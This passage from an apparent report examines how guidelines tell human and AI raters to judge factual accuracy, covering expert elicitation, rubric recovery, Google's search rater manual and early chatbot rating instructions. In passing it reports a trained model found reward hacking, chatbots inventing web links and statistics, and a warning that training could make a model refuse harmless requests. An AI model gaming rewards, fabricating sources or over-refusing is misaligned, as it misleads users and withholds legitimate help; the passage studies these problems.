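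Thinking aloud also takes much longer than giving a score, and most rating software isn't designed to record the reasoning, as *Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) points out. As a result, the collections of ratings that developers already have mostly contain scores without reasons. The paper suggests a quicker method for the future, in which a model writes several possible explanations for a score and the rater picks the one closest to her own.

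Another method is to show the expert two answers and ask which is more accurate, and why. If the only difference is that one says a diet "is linked to" a longer life and the other says it "lengthens" life, her preference suggests a rule about causal language that she might never have mentioned unprompted. The interviewer can then change the wording a little at a time to find where her verdict changes. However, a comparison can only reveal criteria on which the two answers differ, so the interviewer needs some idea beforehand of what might matter.

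Marking passages is easier for the expert, because she can begin by saying where she felt doubt. *Guidelines*, a set of working instructions from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS), applies this to news articles. The annotator reads the whole article, marks two passages that seem well supported, and then marks every passage that prompts doubt. For each doubtful passage, she writes down what a careless reader would conclude and what a careful reader should ask. She also scores the problem from 1 (she still believes the conclusion) to 5 (she doesn't believe it at all).

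One worked example is a report of about 7,000 cases of a drug-resistant fungus in the United States in a year. A careful reader should ask whether 7,000 is a lot and how it compares with other infections, instead of concluding that the fungus has infected many people. The example scores this problem 3. Writing a question is easier than stating a rule, but this question is almost a rule, since a rater could ask what any large number should be compared with.

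Annotators who have to be certain will leave out their hunches, which may contain most of their tacit knowledge. For *BAIT* (2026), a collection of news passages that can trigger cognitive biases in readers, two annotators rated their confidence in each mark from 1 to 3 and were told to mark doubtful passages with low confidence instead of omitting them. High-confidence marks went into the final set automatically. Less confident marks went in if both annotators had made them, and a third annotator decided the rest.

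### Recovering criteria from past judgements

Experts also record choices, scores and comments in their ordinary work. Four recent studies used language models to turn such records into written criteria, without interviewing anyone. In each study, a model then applied the criteria to cases that had not been used to write them. The judgements came from various people, including paid annotators who were not specialists, so the studies test the method more than they test expertise.

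Two of the studies started from choices between answers. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), a language model looks at one choice at a time and proposes principles that would explain it, such as preferring the more polite answer. The method merges near-duplicates, has a model apply each remaining principle to all the choices, and keeps the few that best predict what people chose. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) added an initial check, which tests each proposed set of criteria on the choice it came from and rewrites the set, up to ten times, until the criteria pick the preferred answer. The method then represents the criteria as vectors, selects ones that point in different directions to limit overlap, and sorts them under five headings. The process stopped after 70 choices because further ones were adding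 almost nothing new.

Zhang and colleagues started with human scores. They had a reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps) rate each item 16 times, and kept the first attempt that matched the human score. Another model then used the reasoning in these attempts to write step-by-step instructions and a fuller description of each point on the scale. However, a model can reach the same score as a person for reasons that person never considered.

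In *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026), a model drafts a rubric from comments that reviewers had attached to particular passages, uses it to predict what the reviewer wrote about each passage, and revises the rubric where its predictions are wrong. This is close to what TEIRESIAS did with doctors, except that the expert doesn't have to be present.

The table gives each study's results for an AI rater with and without the recovered criteria. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the rater without the criteria used the original, shorter instructions, and the range covers criteria written from two different models' reasoning.

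| Study | Test | What it measured | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findeis and colleagues | Agreement with people's choices | General preference | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| Xie and colleagues | Factuality part of a benchmark | Accuracy | 65.7% | 74.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Correlation with ratings of chatbot correctness | Accuracy | 0.354 | 0.370–0.378 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Correlation with ratings of whether summaries are factually consistent | Accuracy | 0.166 | 0.177–0.188 |
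| Yoshida and colleagues | Match with comments on research proposals, out of 10 | Content of comments | 3.00 | 3.42 |
| Yoshida and colleagues | Match with comments on essays, out of 10 | Content of comments | 7.98 | 8.71 |

The drop in the first row is weaker evidence against written criteria than it appears. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the AI rater in that test, had already learned what people generally like, so a short list of principles could only simplify what it had learned. Findeis and colleagues therefore also reversed every choice, so that the criteria had to convey a standard opposed to the one the model had learned. Agreement with the reversed choices rose from 26.9% without the criteria to 66.4% with them. This shows that written text can convey a standard from one judge to another, but the reversed standard was crude. A few principles favouring bad answers may have been enough to make the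 model generally choose the worse answer.

Of these tests, the one on ratings of chatbot correctness is the closest to the subject of accuracy, and it showed only a tiny improvement. Zhang and colleagues measured it with Kendall's tau, which compares how two raters rank the same items. Tau started at 0.354, which means that, if ties are ignored, the AI rater and the people put two answers in the same order about 68 times in 100. With the better of the rewritten instructions, this rose to about 69. On another measure of agreement, the intraclass correlation, one set of rewritten instructions raised agreement among the four AI models from 0.578 to 0.649, but raised their agreement with the human ratings only from 0.451 to 0.485. More explicit instructions evidently made the models interpret the task more uniformly, but this doesn't mean that the instructions captured what the human raters had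 in mind.

The gain of almost nine percentage points on factuality is the most impressive result for accuracy, but the criteria came from general preferences, and the test compared the AI rater with a benchmark's answer key, not with specialists' verdicts on the same material. Recovering the criteria from data may also have been unnecessary. Across the whole benchmark, the same AI rater scored 82.3% with the recovered criteria and 83.2% with a prompt that people had written for another test, though the recovered criteria did better on the other three benchmarks that Xie and colleagues tried.

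Yoshida and colleagues report a larger average improvement over nine tasks, from 2.90 to 4.93 out of 10, with another AI model scoring the match. But only the two tasks in the table, research proposals and essays, used comments that people had made during real reviewing. For the other seven, a language model wrote the comments from an existing rubric, so there was certainly a rubric to find. The average gain was about 2.4 points on those seven tasks, compared with 0.4 on proposals and 0.7 on essays. The gain on proposals was also smaller than the variation between repeated runs without a rubric. Comments on essays were easy to predict even without a rubric, probably because the marked text was usually a single word and the comments were about language learners' use of English, which has well-known rules.

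These figures give only a loose upper limit on how much remains tacit. Some of the human judgements were presumably inconsistent, so no set of rules could predict them all. A stronger AI rater might also predict more of them from the same text.

### What was unstated and what stayed out of reach

The criteria are more informative than the scores. From one reviewer's 118 comments on students' research proposals, a model produced a final rubric with nine entries. They include factual claims without citations, theories that the student names but never explains, research questions too broad for a bachelor's thesis, and methods without enough detail. Any of these could go into a guideline unchanged. They are relational knowledge in Collins's sense, because the reviewer applied them repeatedly and a model could state them after reading the comments.

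The same rubric did badly on a comment that depended on knowledge of the subject. A student had written that the computing power needed for large datasets might limit the use of a medical AI model in hospitals. The reviewer objected that developers need this power to train the model, but hospitals don't need it to use the model. Using the learned rubric, the AI model commented that it was relevant to acknowledge the constraint, which scored 3 out of 10 for how well it matched the reviewer's comment. The reviewer easily explained his objection in two sentences, but it rests on a fact about one passage, and no general rule about good proposals would have produced it. The test also made the task easier, because the AI model was given the passages the reviewer had marked and didn't have to find the problems itself.

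The recovered criterion for factual accuracy has the same limit. Xie and colleagues obtained instructions to verify names, numbers, dates, definitions and attributions, to watch for contradictions, and to admit uncertainty instead of guessing. A rater who followed them would catch errors that a hurried reader misses, but would still have to work out how to verify a definition in an unfamiliar field, or which of forty claims to verify first. Used alone, the criterion pointed to the preferred answer in 62.8% of the comparisons where it favoured one, compared with 50% for guessing.

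How much written criteria help depends heavily on the model applying them. With the full set of recovered criteria, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% on the benchmark that includes the factuality questions, up from 74.4% without them. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, rose only from 43.8% to 45.4%. The criteria helped both models, but the gap between them grew from 30.6 to 35.5 points. These results give measurable support to the old argument that applying a rule takes ability the rule itself doesn't supply, and they are a reason not to judge a guideline by how well its most capable readers use it.

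The part of expert judgement that interviews and records can bring out seems to consist of recurring checks, the order in which to make them, and the way to combine the results. The work on formulas suggests that following written rules may make these steps more consistent than they are when experts judge for themselves. Interviews and records did not capture how experts notice which fact matters in a particular case, or the sense of what a field currently accepts that they get from belonging to it. AI raters trained on experts' labels without any rules may learn some of this, but it would still not be written down. Once an expert has noticed the decisive fact for a single prompt, she can still put it into a rubric for that prompt.

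## How Google's instructions to search raters handle accuracy

Google cannot hire a specialist for every web page it wants rated, so it gives one manual to ordinary web users, who number about 16,000 according to TheGuideX's *Google Quality Rater Guidelines in 2026* (2026). The manual, Google's 182-page *General Guidelines* (2025), covers two main jobs: rating Page Quality, which is how well a web page achieves its purpose, and rating Needs Met, which is how well a result serves a particular search. The rules on accuracy are mostly under Page Quality.

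### From leaked manual to public document

Google at first kept the manual confidential, but copies leaked repeatedly. It published a 43-page version in 2013. Version 5.0, which Search Engine Watch dates to March 2014, was a complete rewrite. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Quality Rating Guidelines*, it newly emphasized expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness, or E-A-T. In November 2015 Google released the full manual, which was 160 pages long, according to Search Engine Watch's *Google releases 160 pages of search quality guidelines* (2015). In *Updating Our Search Quality Rating Guidelines* (2015), Google promised to publish big changes from then on, though not every change.

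In December 2022, Google added "experience" to E-A-T, making it E-E-A-T, so that raters would credit first-hand knowledge of a subject (Google, 2022). The guidelines grew from 170 to 181 pages in January 2025, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gain 11 New Pages* attributes the growth largely to rules on spam. The September 2025 edition revised some definitions and added examples. Google told Search Engine Land that this update was minor (*Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*). That edition was still current in April 2026, according to TheGuideX.

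Since 2014, Google has emphasised who writes a page, but it has changed how raters decide which pages need the most scrutiny. The Google Cache's *Google Page Quality Rating Guidelines* summarises an early version, in which pages on sensitive subjects had to come from expert sources and be regularly edited and reviewed. Google (2019) sorted pages by type and labelled any page with advice or information about health, drugs or nutrition "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL), meaning that it could affect a reader's happiness, health, finances or safety.

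The 2025 edition sorts topics by the harm that an error could do. When to go to the emergency room is clearly a YMYL topic. How often to replace a toothbrush is only a possible one, because slightly imperfect advice is unlikely to hurt anyone. This approach is more sensible than the older one but harder to apply. Raters can recognise a medical page by reading it, but they need some medical knowledge to tell whether a small error on it would be dangerous. The 2025 edition also has a section called "Harmfully Misleading Information", the counterpart of the 2019 section "Pages that Potentially Misinform Users".

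Google does not ask its Page Quality raters for that knowledge. In both 2019 and 2025 it listed the same three requirements for them: experience using the web as an ordinary person, thorough knowledge of the guidelines, and practice.

### A short definition and its substitutes

For informational pages, Google defines accuracy in one circular sentence, telling raters to consider "the extent to which the content is factually accurate". For YMYL pages, Google also asks them to consider consistency with "well-established expert consensus", which helps only raters who can find out what the consensus is.

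Google gives raters more specific instructions for rating a page with errors than for finding the errors. Mild inaccuracies on an informational page are evidence for a Low rating. Inaccuracies justify the Lowest rating if they are harmful, or if there are so many that the page feels untrustworthy. Getting a celebrity's height wrong, for example, does not make a page harmfully misleading. To find errors, Google tells raters to research the claims that matter "to the extent the task time allows", and to look for reliable sources and expert consensus if they are unsure.

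Most of Google's practical guidance is about judging the source. Raters must research every site's reputation, for example by searching for its name while excluding its own pages. On YMYL topics they should go by what experts in the field think of the site, and a professional society's recommendation is strong evidence. An author's degrees, employment history and citations also count, as do signs of skill on the page itself. Google's example of such skill is a video of a hairdresser at work, but skill is much easier to see there than in a paragraph about drug doses. Google puts trust at the centre of E-E-A-T and defines a trustworthy page as accurate, honest, safe and reliable. Raters use experience, expertise and authoritativeness to judge trust, so in practice they often infer that a page is accurate from who wrote it.

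Three of Google's worked examples show this:

| Page | Rating | Google's main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal flu, on a medical reference site | Highest | The site's reputation and authority |
| How long the flu lasts | Low | No evidence that the author has medical expertise |
| How to cure stomach flu | Lowest | Poor writing, no medical expertise, advice inconsistent with standard guidance |

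Google mentions the page's claims only in the third case, and even there it doesn't identify the bad advice. It also justifies the strict standard for that page by citing hospitalisations and deaths from "the flu", although stomach flu is a gut infection unrelated to influenza. The strict standard is still right, because gut infections can kill too, but a rater learning from the example might miss a mix-up that a doctor would notice.

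### Rating a page about ibuprofen

Suppose that the five true claims about ibuprofen from the earlier example appear on a web page about back pain, in a paragraph for people who take blood pressure medicines. The page belongs to a small physiotherapy clinic and names one of its physiotherapists as the author. Like the chatbot's answer, it leaves out the warning about kidney damage. A rater following the 2025 edition would go through roughly these steps:

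1. **Purpose.** The rater decides why the page exists. Google lists common purposes, and this page plainly gives information. Google tells her to give the Lowest rating if she believes that the clinic wrote the page mainly to get clicks on paid links, but it leaves her to judge whether that is so.

2. **Topic.** She decides whether the topic is YMYL, and Google offers two questions to help. Would a careful person consult experts to prevent harm, or could even minor inaccuracies cause harm? Would most people be content to ask their friends? For ibuprofen and a sore back, the answer to all of these may be yes, so the questions point in opposite directions. The examples settle it if she thinks the page is more like one on sleep medicines in pregnancy, which Google leaves to experts, than one on toothbrushes.

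3. **Harm.** She looks for claims that plain facts refute, that contradict expert consensus or that have no reasonable basis. Google's examples include false election dates and lemons that cure cancer. She has to choose which of the clinic's claims to check in the time available. If she checks all five, she finds that they are true. The missing warning gives her nothing to check.

4. **Main content.** She spends a few minutes on the text and judges its effort, originality, skill and accuracy. Google does have an example of an omission: a list of the world's tallest mountains without Mount Everest is Low because it "lacks accuracy and effort". But most people know that Everest belongs on the list, and few know about the kidney warning. Her best chance of discovering it is to follow Google's suggestion of looking at other pages on the same topic, which Google makes for raters who are unsure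 about quality.

5. **Reputation.** She searches for outside opinions of the clinic and finds a few happy patients, who can tell her little about its knowledge of medicines. Google warns that small sites often have no reputation information and that this is neither a good nor a bad sign. It then tells her to pay extra attention to the other considerations, which sends her back to the text.

6. **Expertise.** She decides whether a physiotherapist is expert enough to write about drug interactions. Google contrasts a skilled electrician with an antique-homes enthusiast who knows nothing about wiring. That example doesn't help with a health professional writing slightly outside her field, so the decision is the rater's.

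7. **Overall rating.** She moves a slider with nine positions, from Lowest to Highest. Google gives no weights for combining her findings. A single Low attribute is enough for a Low rating, but a page with some High qualities and one sign of Low quality can also be Medium.

One rater might accept the physiotherapist as an expert and choose High, while another might not and choose Low. Both would have followed the manual. Like the second rater, a pharmacist would mark the page down, but because of the kidney warning, which neither rater had to notice to choose a rating.

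### Judging the source instead of the claim

Asking raters to check who is behind a claim, instead of whether it is true, makes the job possible for a non-expert. A rater can find out in a few minutes that a major hospital runs a site, but she could not check its account of meningitis in that time. This helps with the second test of codification, whether written rules let a non-expert reach expert verdicts. The method is also good at exposing fraud. In one of Google's examples, a shop selling children's jungle gyms looks respectable, but reviews and a news article describe customers who paid and received nothing.

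A site's reputation is reasonable evidence of its accuracy where experts check one another's work and mistakes damage that reputation. A hospital's pages are probably more accurate on average than an anonymous blog's. But a rater has to judge a single page, and the site's average may be a poor guide to that page's accuracy.

Google anticipates that reputable sites can publish errors, and tells raters to give harmfully misleading pages the Lowest rating "regardless of the source". But raters can apply that rule only if they notice the error, and a good reputation gives them less reason to look for one. Google cites the Cleveland Clinic's standing among American hospitals as the reason that "Users can trust medical information on this website". That standing depends largely on how well the hospital treats patients, so it is weak evidence that a particular page about drug doses is up to date.

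A page from an unidentified source can also be accurate. Google gives the Lowest rating to a page about dry socket, a painful complication of having a tooth removed, because the site does not reveal who is responsible for it. Google does not dispute the dental information in its explanation. The rating is defensible for a search engine, since readers cannot know whether to believe the page either, but it could be completely wrong as a label for accuracy.

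Expert consensus can also change. Doctors used to advise parents to keep peanuts away from babies at high risk of allergy. In 2015 a large trial found that feeding these babies peanut early prevented most peanut allergies, and official advice later reversed. A page that recommended early peanut just before the reversal was right, but it contradicted the older guidance. Google exempts "reasonably debatable" claims from its rule on misleading information. This would protect such a page if the rater knew that specialists had begun to disagree, but a rater who found only the older guidance would not know that.

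Website owners have also learned to imitate the signs of a good source. Some buy the expired web address of a school or charity and fill the site with unrelated content. In Google's example, a rural education organisation's former address now leads to a page about the Hong Kong lottery. Others pay a newspaper to host their articles, or invent authors with AI-generated portraits. Google has added rules against these tricks, but admits that no list of deceptive pages will be complete because deceivers keep adapting. This is much like the reward hacking that Mahmoud and colleagues found in a trained model, except that here people do the optimising.

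The manual may even help them. Zyppy's *I Secretly Worked As A Google Search Quality Rater (You Can Too)*, written by a search marketer who took a rating job, reports that many people in the trade treat the manual as a roadmap to what Google wants. Google's John Mueller has said that it is not a guide to ranking (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026).

### Whether the ratings affect ranking

Google has long described ratings as a way of testing its search engine. In 2015 it wrote that ratings help it understand its experiments and "do not determine individual site rankings", and Google (2023) repeated that they "don't directly influence ranking". Google's *An overview of our rater guidelines for Search* describes a typical test, in which a rater compares results from the current system with those from a proposed one.

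Evidence from the US government's antitrust case against Google shows that the company also uses ratings for training. Oard (2023), in *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard*, presented a table of ranking components adapted from a slide by Google's expert witness. Google fine-tuned two components, RankBrain and DeepRank, on raters' scores. It trained a third, RankEmbedBERT, on documents, searches, click records and raters' scores. For a fourth, Navboost, it chose some parameter values to raise the results' scores. Oard, who was disputing the Google expert's conclusions, called this "teaching to the test". He argued that the same scores exaggerated Google's lead over Bing, because Microsoft had not trained Bing on them.

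Two later documents also describe Google using raters' judgements to build its ranking systems. According to notes of a call with the Google engineer Hyung-Jin Kim, filed in the case as the Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), engineers build most of Google's ranking signals by fitting a curve to relevant data, such as page content, clicks and raters' labels. Search Engine Roundtable (2025) reported that the court's ruling on remedies describes RankEmbedBERT as using 70 days of search logs and raters' scores, but cautioned that court documents may not describe how Google Search works today. PPC Land's *Google's RankEmbed system forced to share secrets in antitrust remedy* attributes the description to testimony by Pandu Nayak, a Google vice-president.

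Google's statement and the court evidence are compatible if "directly" is read narrowly. A rater's Low rating for the clinic's page does not itself move that page down the results, but it can become one of many examples from which a model learns what poorly rated results have in common. The model then helps to rank all pages, including the clinic's. A reward model for a chatbot works in much the same way. In both cases, an error can have a large effect if many raters share it, though a single rating has little effect.

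The evidence shows that Google uses ratings for more than measuring its systems, and its manual has become more open about this. In 2019 Google told raters only that it would use their ratings to evaluate search engines. In 2025 it added that ratings also help to improve search engines "by providing examples of helpful and unhelpful results".

It is less clear whether the models learn the raters' habit of judging accuracy by reputation. Kim described a page quality score that Google understands as trustworthiness and that depends largely on the site, but the notes do not show that raters' labels go into it. The scores in Oard's table are called IS, for "information satisfaction", and his slides do not report Page Quality ratings separately. Kim also explained that engineers keep most signals simple enough to adjust by hand, so they can correct some faults that the data introduce.

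In internal documents that Oard quoted, Google's staff warned that raters undervalue fresh results and that "Raters may not understand technical queries". Some of Google's ranking models may therefore have learned from scores given by people who did not understand the technical queries.

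## How instructions for rating chatbot answers have changed

A search rater can look up who runs a website, but knowing who runs a chatbot doesn't help much, because it answers questions on every subject under one name. Chatbot developers have therefore had to tell raters how to judge the answer itself. Between 2020 and 2023, six projects published some or all of their instructions to raters.

OpenAI ran the first three studies. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), raters compared short summaries of Reddit posts. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a model trained to search the web and answer questions with quotations from its sources. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Anthropic then described its early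 assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues, 2022). DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced a chatbot called Sparrow in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), and Meta described its raters' work in *Llama 2*.

| Project | What accuracy meant | Did raters look things up? | Who the raters were | Reported agreement |
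|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | The summary matches the post | No need, since they had the post | Freelancers and agency workers, kept on if they were fast enough and agreed with the researchers | 73% with researchers, 72% with each other |
| Nakano and colleagues | A reliable reference or common knowledge backs each claim | Not required | 56 contractors, mostly graduates | 74% with researchers, 73% with each other |
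| Ouyang and colleagues | The information is accurate and doesn't mislead | No instruction to do so | About 40 contractors who passed a screening test | 73% with each other |
| Bai and colleagues | The answer is honest and invents nothing | Asked to, but not expected to do much | American crowdworkers and freelancers, about 30 of them regulars | 63% with researchers |
| Sparrow | The answer is plausible and the quoted evidence supports it | No | British residents with degrees and English as a first language | 67% on the best of three answers |
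| *Llama 2* | Answers should be "truthful", with no fuller definition | No instruction to do so | Contractors who passed tests of English and of agreement with Meta's criteria | 0.37 to 0.55 on a chance-corrected scale |

The agreement figures are only roughly comparable, because the projects set different tasks and calculated agreement in different ways.

### Truth or support by a source

Stiennon and colleagues had the easiest definition of accuracy to apply. Raters who scored accuracy answered the question "does the factual information in the summary accurately match the post?", which required no outside knowledge. If a summary added anything the post didn't mention, it could score at most 5 out of 7, even if the addition was true. Before reading the post and comparing two summaries, raters also wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed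 after reading the post.

Most questions to a chatbot come without a text to check the answer against. Nakano and colleagues dealt with this by having the model collect quotations as it browsed. Raters marked whether each claim was "either backed up by a reliable reference, or common knowledge". They didn't have to do their own research, which the researchers thought would be difficult and subjective. They still had to rate how trustworthy each reference was, so they faced much the same problem as Google's search raters.

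The same team used nearly the opposite instructions for one test, which compared the model's answers with popular answers by Reddit users. Because Reddit answers usually lack citations, the researchers removed the model's references. They hired new raters, asked them which answer was more factually accurate, and told them to use a search engine to check any claim that wasn't obvious to them. Nakano and colleagues considered this comparison less meaningful than the ones with references, partly because fact-checking often takes expertise even with a search engine.

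Under the shorter instructions, an answer also counted as accurate if it had been accurate at any time in the previous ten years, so Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden were all acceptable as the current president of the United States. This rule was fair to people who had answered on Reddit years earlier, but a rater who applied it to medicine would have to accept advice that doctors had since abandoned.

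DeepMind asked its raters two questions about each answer that came with evidence. The first was whether the answer was plausible, meaning reasonable, on topic and possibly true. The second was whether the evidence supported it, which DeepMind explained as "the evidence convinces you that the answer is correct". This explanation mixes support with trust in the source, because a rater who distrusts the website can remain unconvinced by a quotation that contains exactly the same claim as the answer.

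DeepMind warned that an answer could pass both questions and still be wrong. To get a rough idea of how often Sparrow was correct, some of the researchers checked 100 conversations against outside sources and judged about 80% of its answers true or mostly true. In a separate test, raters had judged 78% of the answers Sparrow gave with evidence to be both plausible and supported. The two figures come from different conversations, so their closeness doesn't show that the same answers would pass both checks.

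InstructGPT's raters had the broadest definition of a truthful output, one that "contains accurate information, and doesn't mislead the user". In summaries, this meant adding nothing to the original. In other tasks, it meant avoiding clear falsehoods and correcting false assumptions. If a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, for example, the model should reject the premise instead of replying that the reason is unclear. The requirement not to mislead would also cover the omission in the earlier ibuprofen answer, but only if the rater already knew about the danger, since the instructions printed in the paper don't include looking anything up.

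### Asking raters to check

Bai and colleagues' longer instructions told raters to fact-check specific claims and to "Be very careful not to reward the AI for telling you something false". Even so, the researchers did not expect much fact-checking, and they report that raters often preferred answers containing invented web addresses, though following the links would have shown that they didn't work. A developer therefore cannot assume that raters have checked an answer just because the guidelines tell them to.

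Some researchers have barred raters from checking facts. For an experiment on common misconceptions, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) gave crowdworkers only a prompt and the responses, asked which response was better and told them not to consult outside sources. This at least put all the raters under the same conditions. If raters are told to check and only some do, a developer can't tell which verdicts rest on evidence.

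Bai and colleagues also gave raters shortcuts that required little knowledge of the subject. They told raters to be suspicious of statistics, and especially of web links, because the model had no internet access and often made them up. In one example, a user asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs and the model gives an exact price. The instructions call this a terrible response because the model could not have known the price.

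The rule was right for that model but would be wrong for a chatbot that can search for flights. Rules based on a model's known weaknesses are among the most useful for non-experts, but they need replacing whenever the model changes.

### How much accuracy should count

When one answer is more accurate and another more useful, raters need to know which quality matters more. Stiennon and colleagues gave raters a list of six qualities in order of importance. Accuracy came third, after how well the summary represented the post and how clear it was. Nakano and colleagues put accuracy first, telling raters to consider whether an answer contained unsupported information before considering whether it answered the question.

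Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI changed raters' priorities partway through. They told raters producing training data to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The researchers explained that a model trained with these later priorities might learn to refuse harmless requests, and they left that problem for later.

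Despite this mismatch, InstructGPT made things up only 21% of the time on tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the model it was built from. Raters who put helpfulness first presumably still marked down many inventions, because a summary with invented details isn't much help. Rating for helpfulness would be less effective at reducing errors that raters couldn't see.

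For the final evaluations, OpenAI also told raters to make an exception and prefer an output that was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. This rule is sensible if raters know how inaccurate each output is. But a rater who misses an error will think the two outputs are equally truthful and, following the instructions, choose the more helpful one.

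The other three projects gave no clear ranking. Bai and colleagues asked raters for the "more helpful and honest" response, treating the two qualities as a single standard. Sparrow's raters answered the questions about evidence and then chose whichever response they thought best. Meta collected separate judgements of helpfulness and safety and trained a reward model on each, so accuracy counted mainly as part of helpfulness. Meta also asked the people who wrote example answers to be truthful, and to put harmlessness above helpfulness if a prompt could lead to a problematic answer.

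For medical questions, DeepMind largely avoided the need to judge accuracy. Its rule was that Sparrow should not offer medical advice and should suggest asking a doctor, though it could discuss biology and medicine in general. Anthropic's raters had a milder rule, to favour answers that encouraged the user to seek expert advice on important questions. Under either rule, a rater who knew nothing about the drugs could mark down the ibuprofen answer for not sending the patient to a doctor or pharmacist.

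A rule of this kind may protect patients better than asking a non-expert to check the claims. But it treats good and bad medical advice alike, so it doesn't show developers whether the advice is accurate. It was also hard to train into the model. When people tried to make Sparrow break the rule on medical advice, it was no better at following it than the untrained version. The researchers suggest this was partly because Sparrow often found convincing search results on medical topics.

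### Detailed rules or the rater's own sense

OpenAI chose detailed instructions because raters in an earlier project had judged something other than the quality researchers wanted the model to learn. Stiennon and colleagues therefore began by comparing many summaries themselves. They discussed their disagreements with a few raters before drafting instructions for the rest. New raters went through paid training, in which they were sometimes immediately shown which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Later they could ask questions in a chat room, at office hours or on video calls.

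Even so, the instructions don't give rules for the most difficult part of the job. Stiennon and colleagues told raters that "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions" and that they would pick this up through practice and feedback. Like Collins's laser builders, the raters had to learn part of the job from people who already knew how to do it.

The researchers' agreement with each other suggests how much that contact mattered. They knew the instructions as well as anyone, but on one set of comparisons they agreed only 73% of the time. Agreement rose to about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons. Part of that rise may only be because people who discuss a case tend to settle on the same answer, whether or not it is right.

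Bai and colleagues, by contrast, largely let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, arguing that human feedback is most valuable where people's intuitions are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". They chose raters who wrote good and varied conversations, and did not filter them by agreement. They later described their 63% agreement with the raters as poor compared with similar projects.

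The looser instructions may not have caused all of the difference. Anthropic's raters made up their own conversations, and the researchers noticed that raters who often chose difficult topics tended to agree less with reviewers. Relying on intuition is reasonable for qualities such as tone, because the rater is the kind of person the answer is meant to please. Intuition is less reliable for accuracy. For example, the instructions include an invented statistic that 70% of households with several pets have trouble with their pets, and a rater has no useful intuition about whether that is true.

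DeepMind wrote 23 short rules for its chatbot Sparrow, including "do not say things that are obviously false". Raters could understand each rule without reading the others. In 1,078 conversations, people tried to make a chatbot break either one specific rule about harm or a general rule against harmful statements, which listed the specific rules as examples. People who aimed at a specific rule were more likely to get the chatbot to break that rule than people given the general rule. This makes specific rules a good way to collect examples of a known problem.

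At least 19 of the 566 conversations aimed at the general rule turned up harms that the specific rules didn't cover, all involving misinformation or hazardous information. The experiment was about harm, so it doesn't measure how well raters judge accuracy. But it suggests that a list of ways an answer can be wrong is especially likely to be incomplete, and that guidelines should let raters report errors that fit none of the rules.

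Developers have since reused some of this wording for AI raters. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) adapted wording from Stiennon and colleagues for its prompt for judging summaries. Its prompt for judging harmful answers includes instructions to consider the response carefully and "use your overall judgement", similar to those Anthropic had given its crowdworkers.

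### One verdict or several scores

Instructions can ask for a single preference or for separate scores on accuracy and other qualities. Nakano and colleagues asked for both. Raters read the first answer, rated its references, and marked each claim for support and relevance. They then did the same for the second answer, compared the two on several qualities and gave an overall verdict. Each comparison took about ten minutes on average.

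The researchers used only the overall verdict in training, and they merged "much better" with "better". Training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings as well did not significantly improve it. The claim-by-claim work therefore affected the model only if it changed the rater's final choice. For most of the project, raters had to complete every step in only a tenth of the comparisons and could go straight to the verdict in the rest.

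DeepMind had more success with separate judgements. Its reward model predicted raters' preferences better when the researchers also trained it to predict whether raters had found an answer plausible and supported. The two projects differed in many other ways, so it is hard to tell why the extra information helped only one of them.

Separate scores are useful for evaluation. If a single preference score rises during training, a developer can't tell whether the answers have become more accurate or just more pleasant to read. Stiennon and colleagues asked for separate scores on accuracy, coverage (how much of the important information a summary includes), coherence and overall quality. Their trained models scored higher on all four, most of all on coverage. InstructGPT's raters likewise recorded whether each output contained invented information before ranking the outputs for overall quality.

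### Common flaws in guidelines

Written instructions often have faults that their authors miss. *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines* (2024) examined the guidelines that researchers had published with their studies of machine-written text, and found at least one flaw in 77% of them. It sorts the flaws into eight types:

- ethical issues, such as a disregard for raters' privacy
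- unconscious bias, where the wording favours certain results
- ambiguous definitions
- unclear ratings, where the guideline doesn't explain the points on a scale
- edge cases that the guideline doesn't cover
- prior knowledge that raters may not have
- inflexible instructions, which are too rigid or complicated to follow
- other flaws

Some of the accuracy instructions described above have similar faults. Stiennon and colleagues' seven-point scale has unclear ratings. The rubric describes scores of 1, 4, 5 and 7, and a list of common questions deals with 6, but raters had to work out for themselves what separates a 2 from a 3. Nakano and colleagues assume prior knowledge in their rule that a claim needs no reference if it is common knowledge. A nurse and an accountant could both follow that rule carefully and disagree about whether everyone knows that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach.

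The study is preliminary by its own description, and a flaw in the wording doesn't necessarily change any verdicts. It also isn't safe to rely on raters to notice flaws. All 19 of InstructGPT's raters who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear, yet the project's raters disagreed with each other on more than a quarter of comparisons. Some of those comparisons were probably close calls, but raters can also find an instruction clear and still understand it differently from each other.

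### What is known of commercial practice

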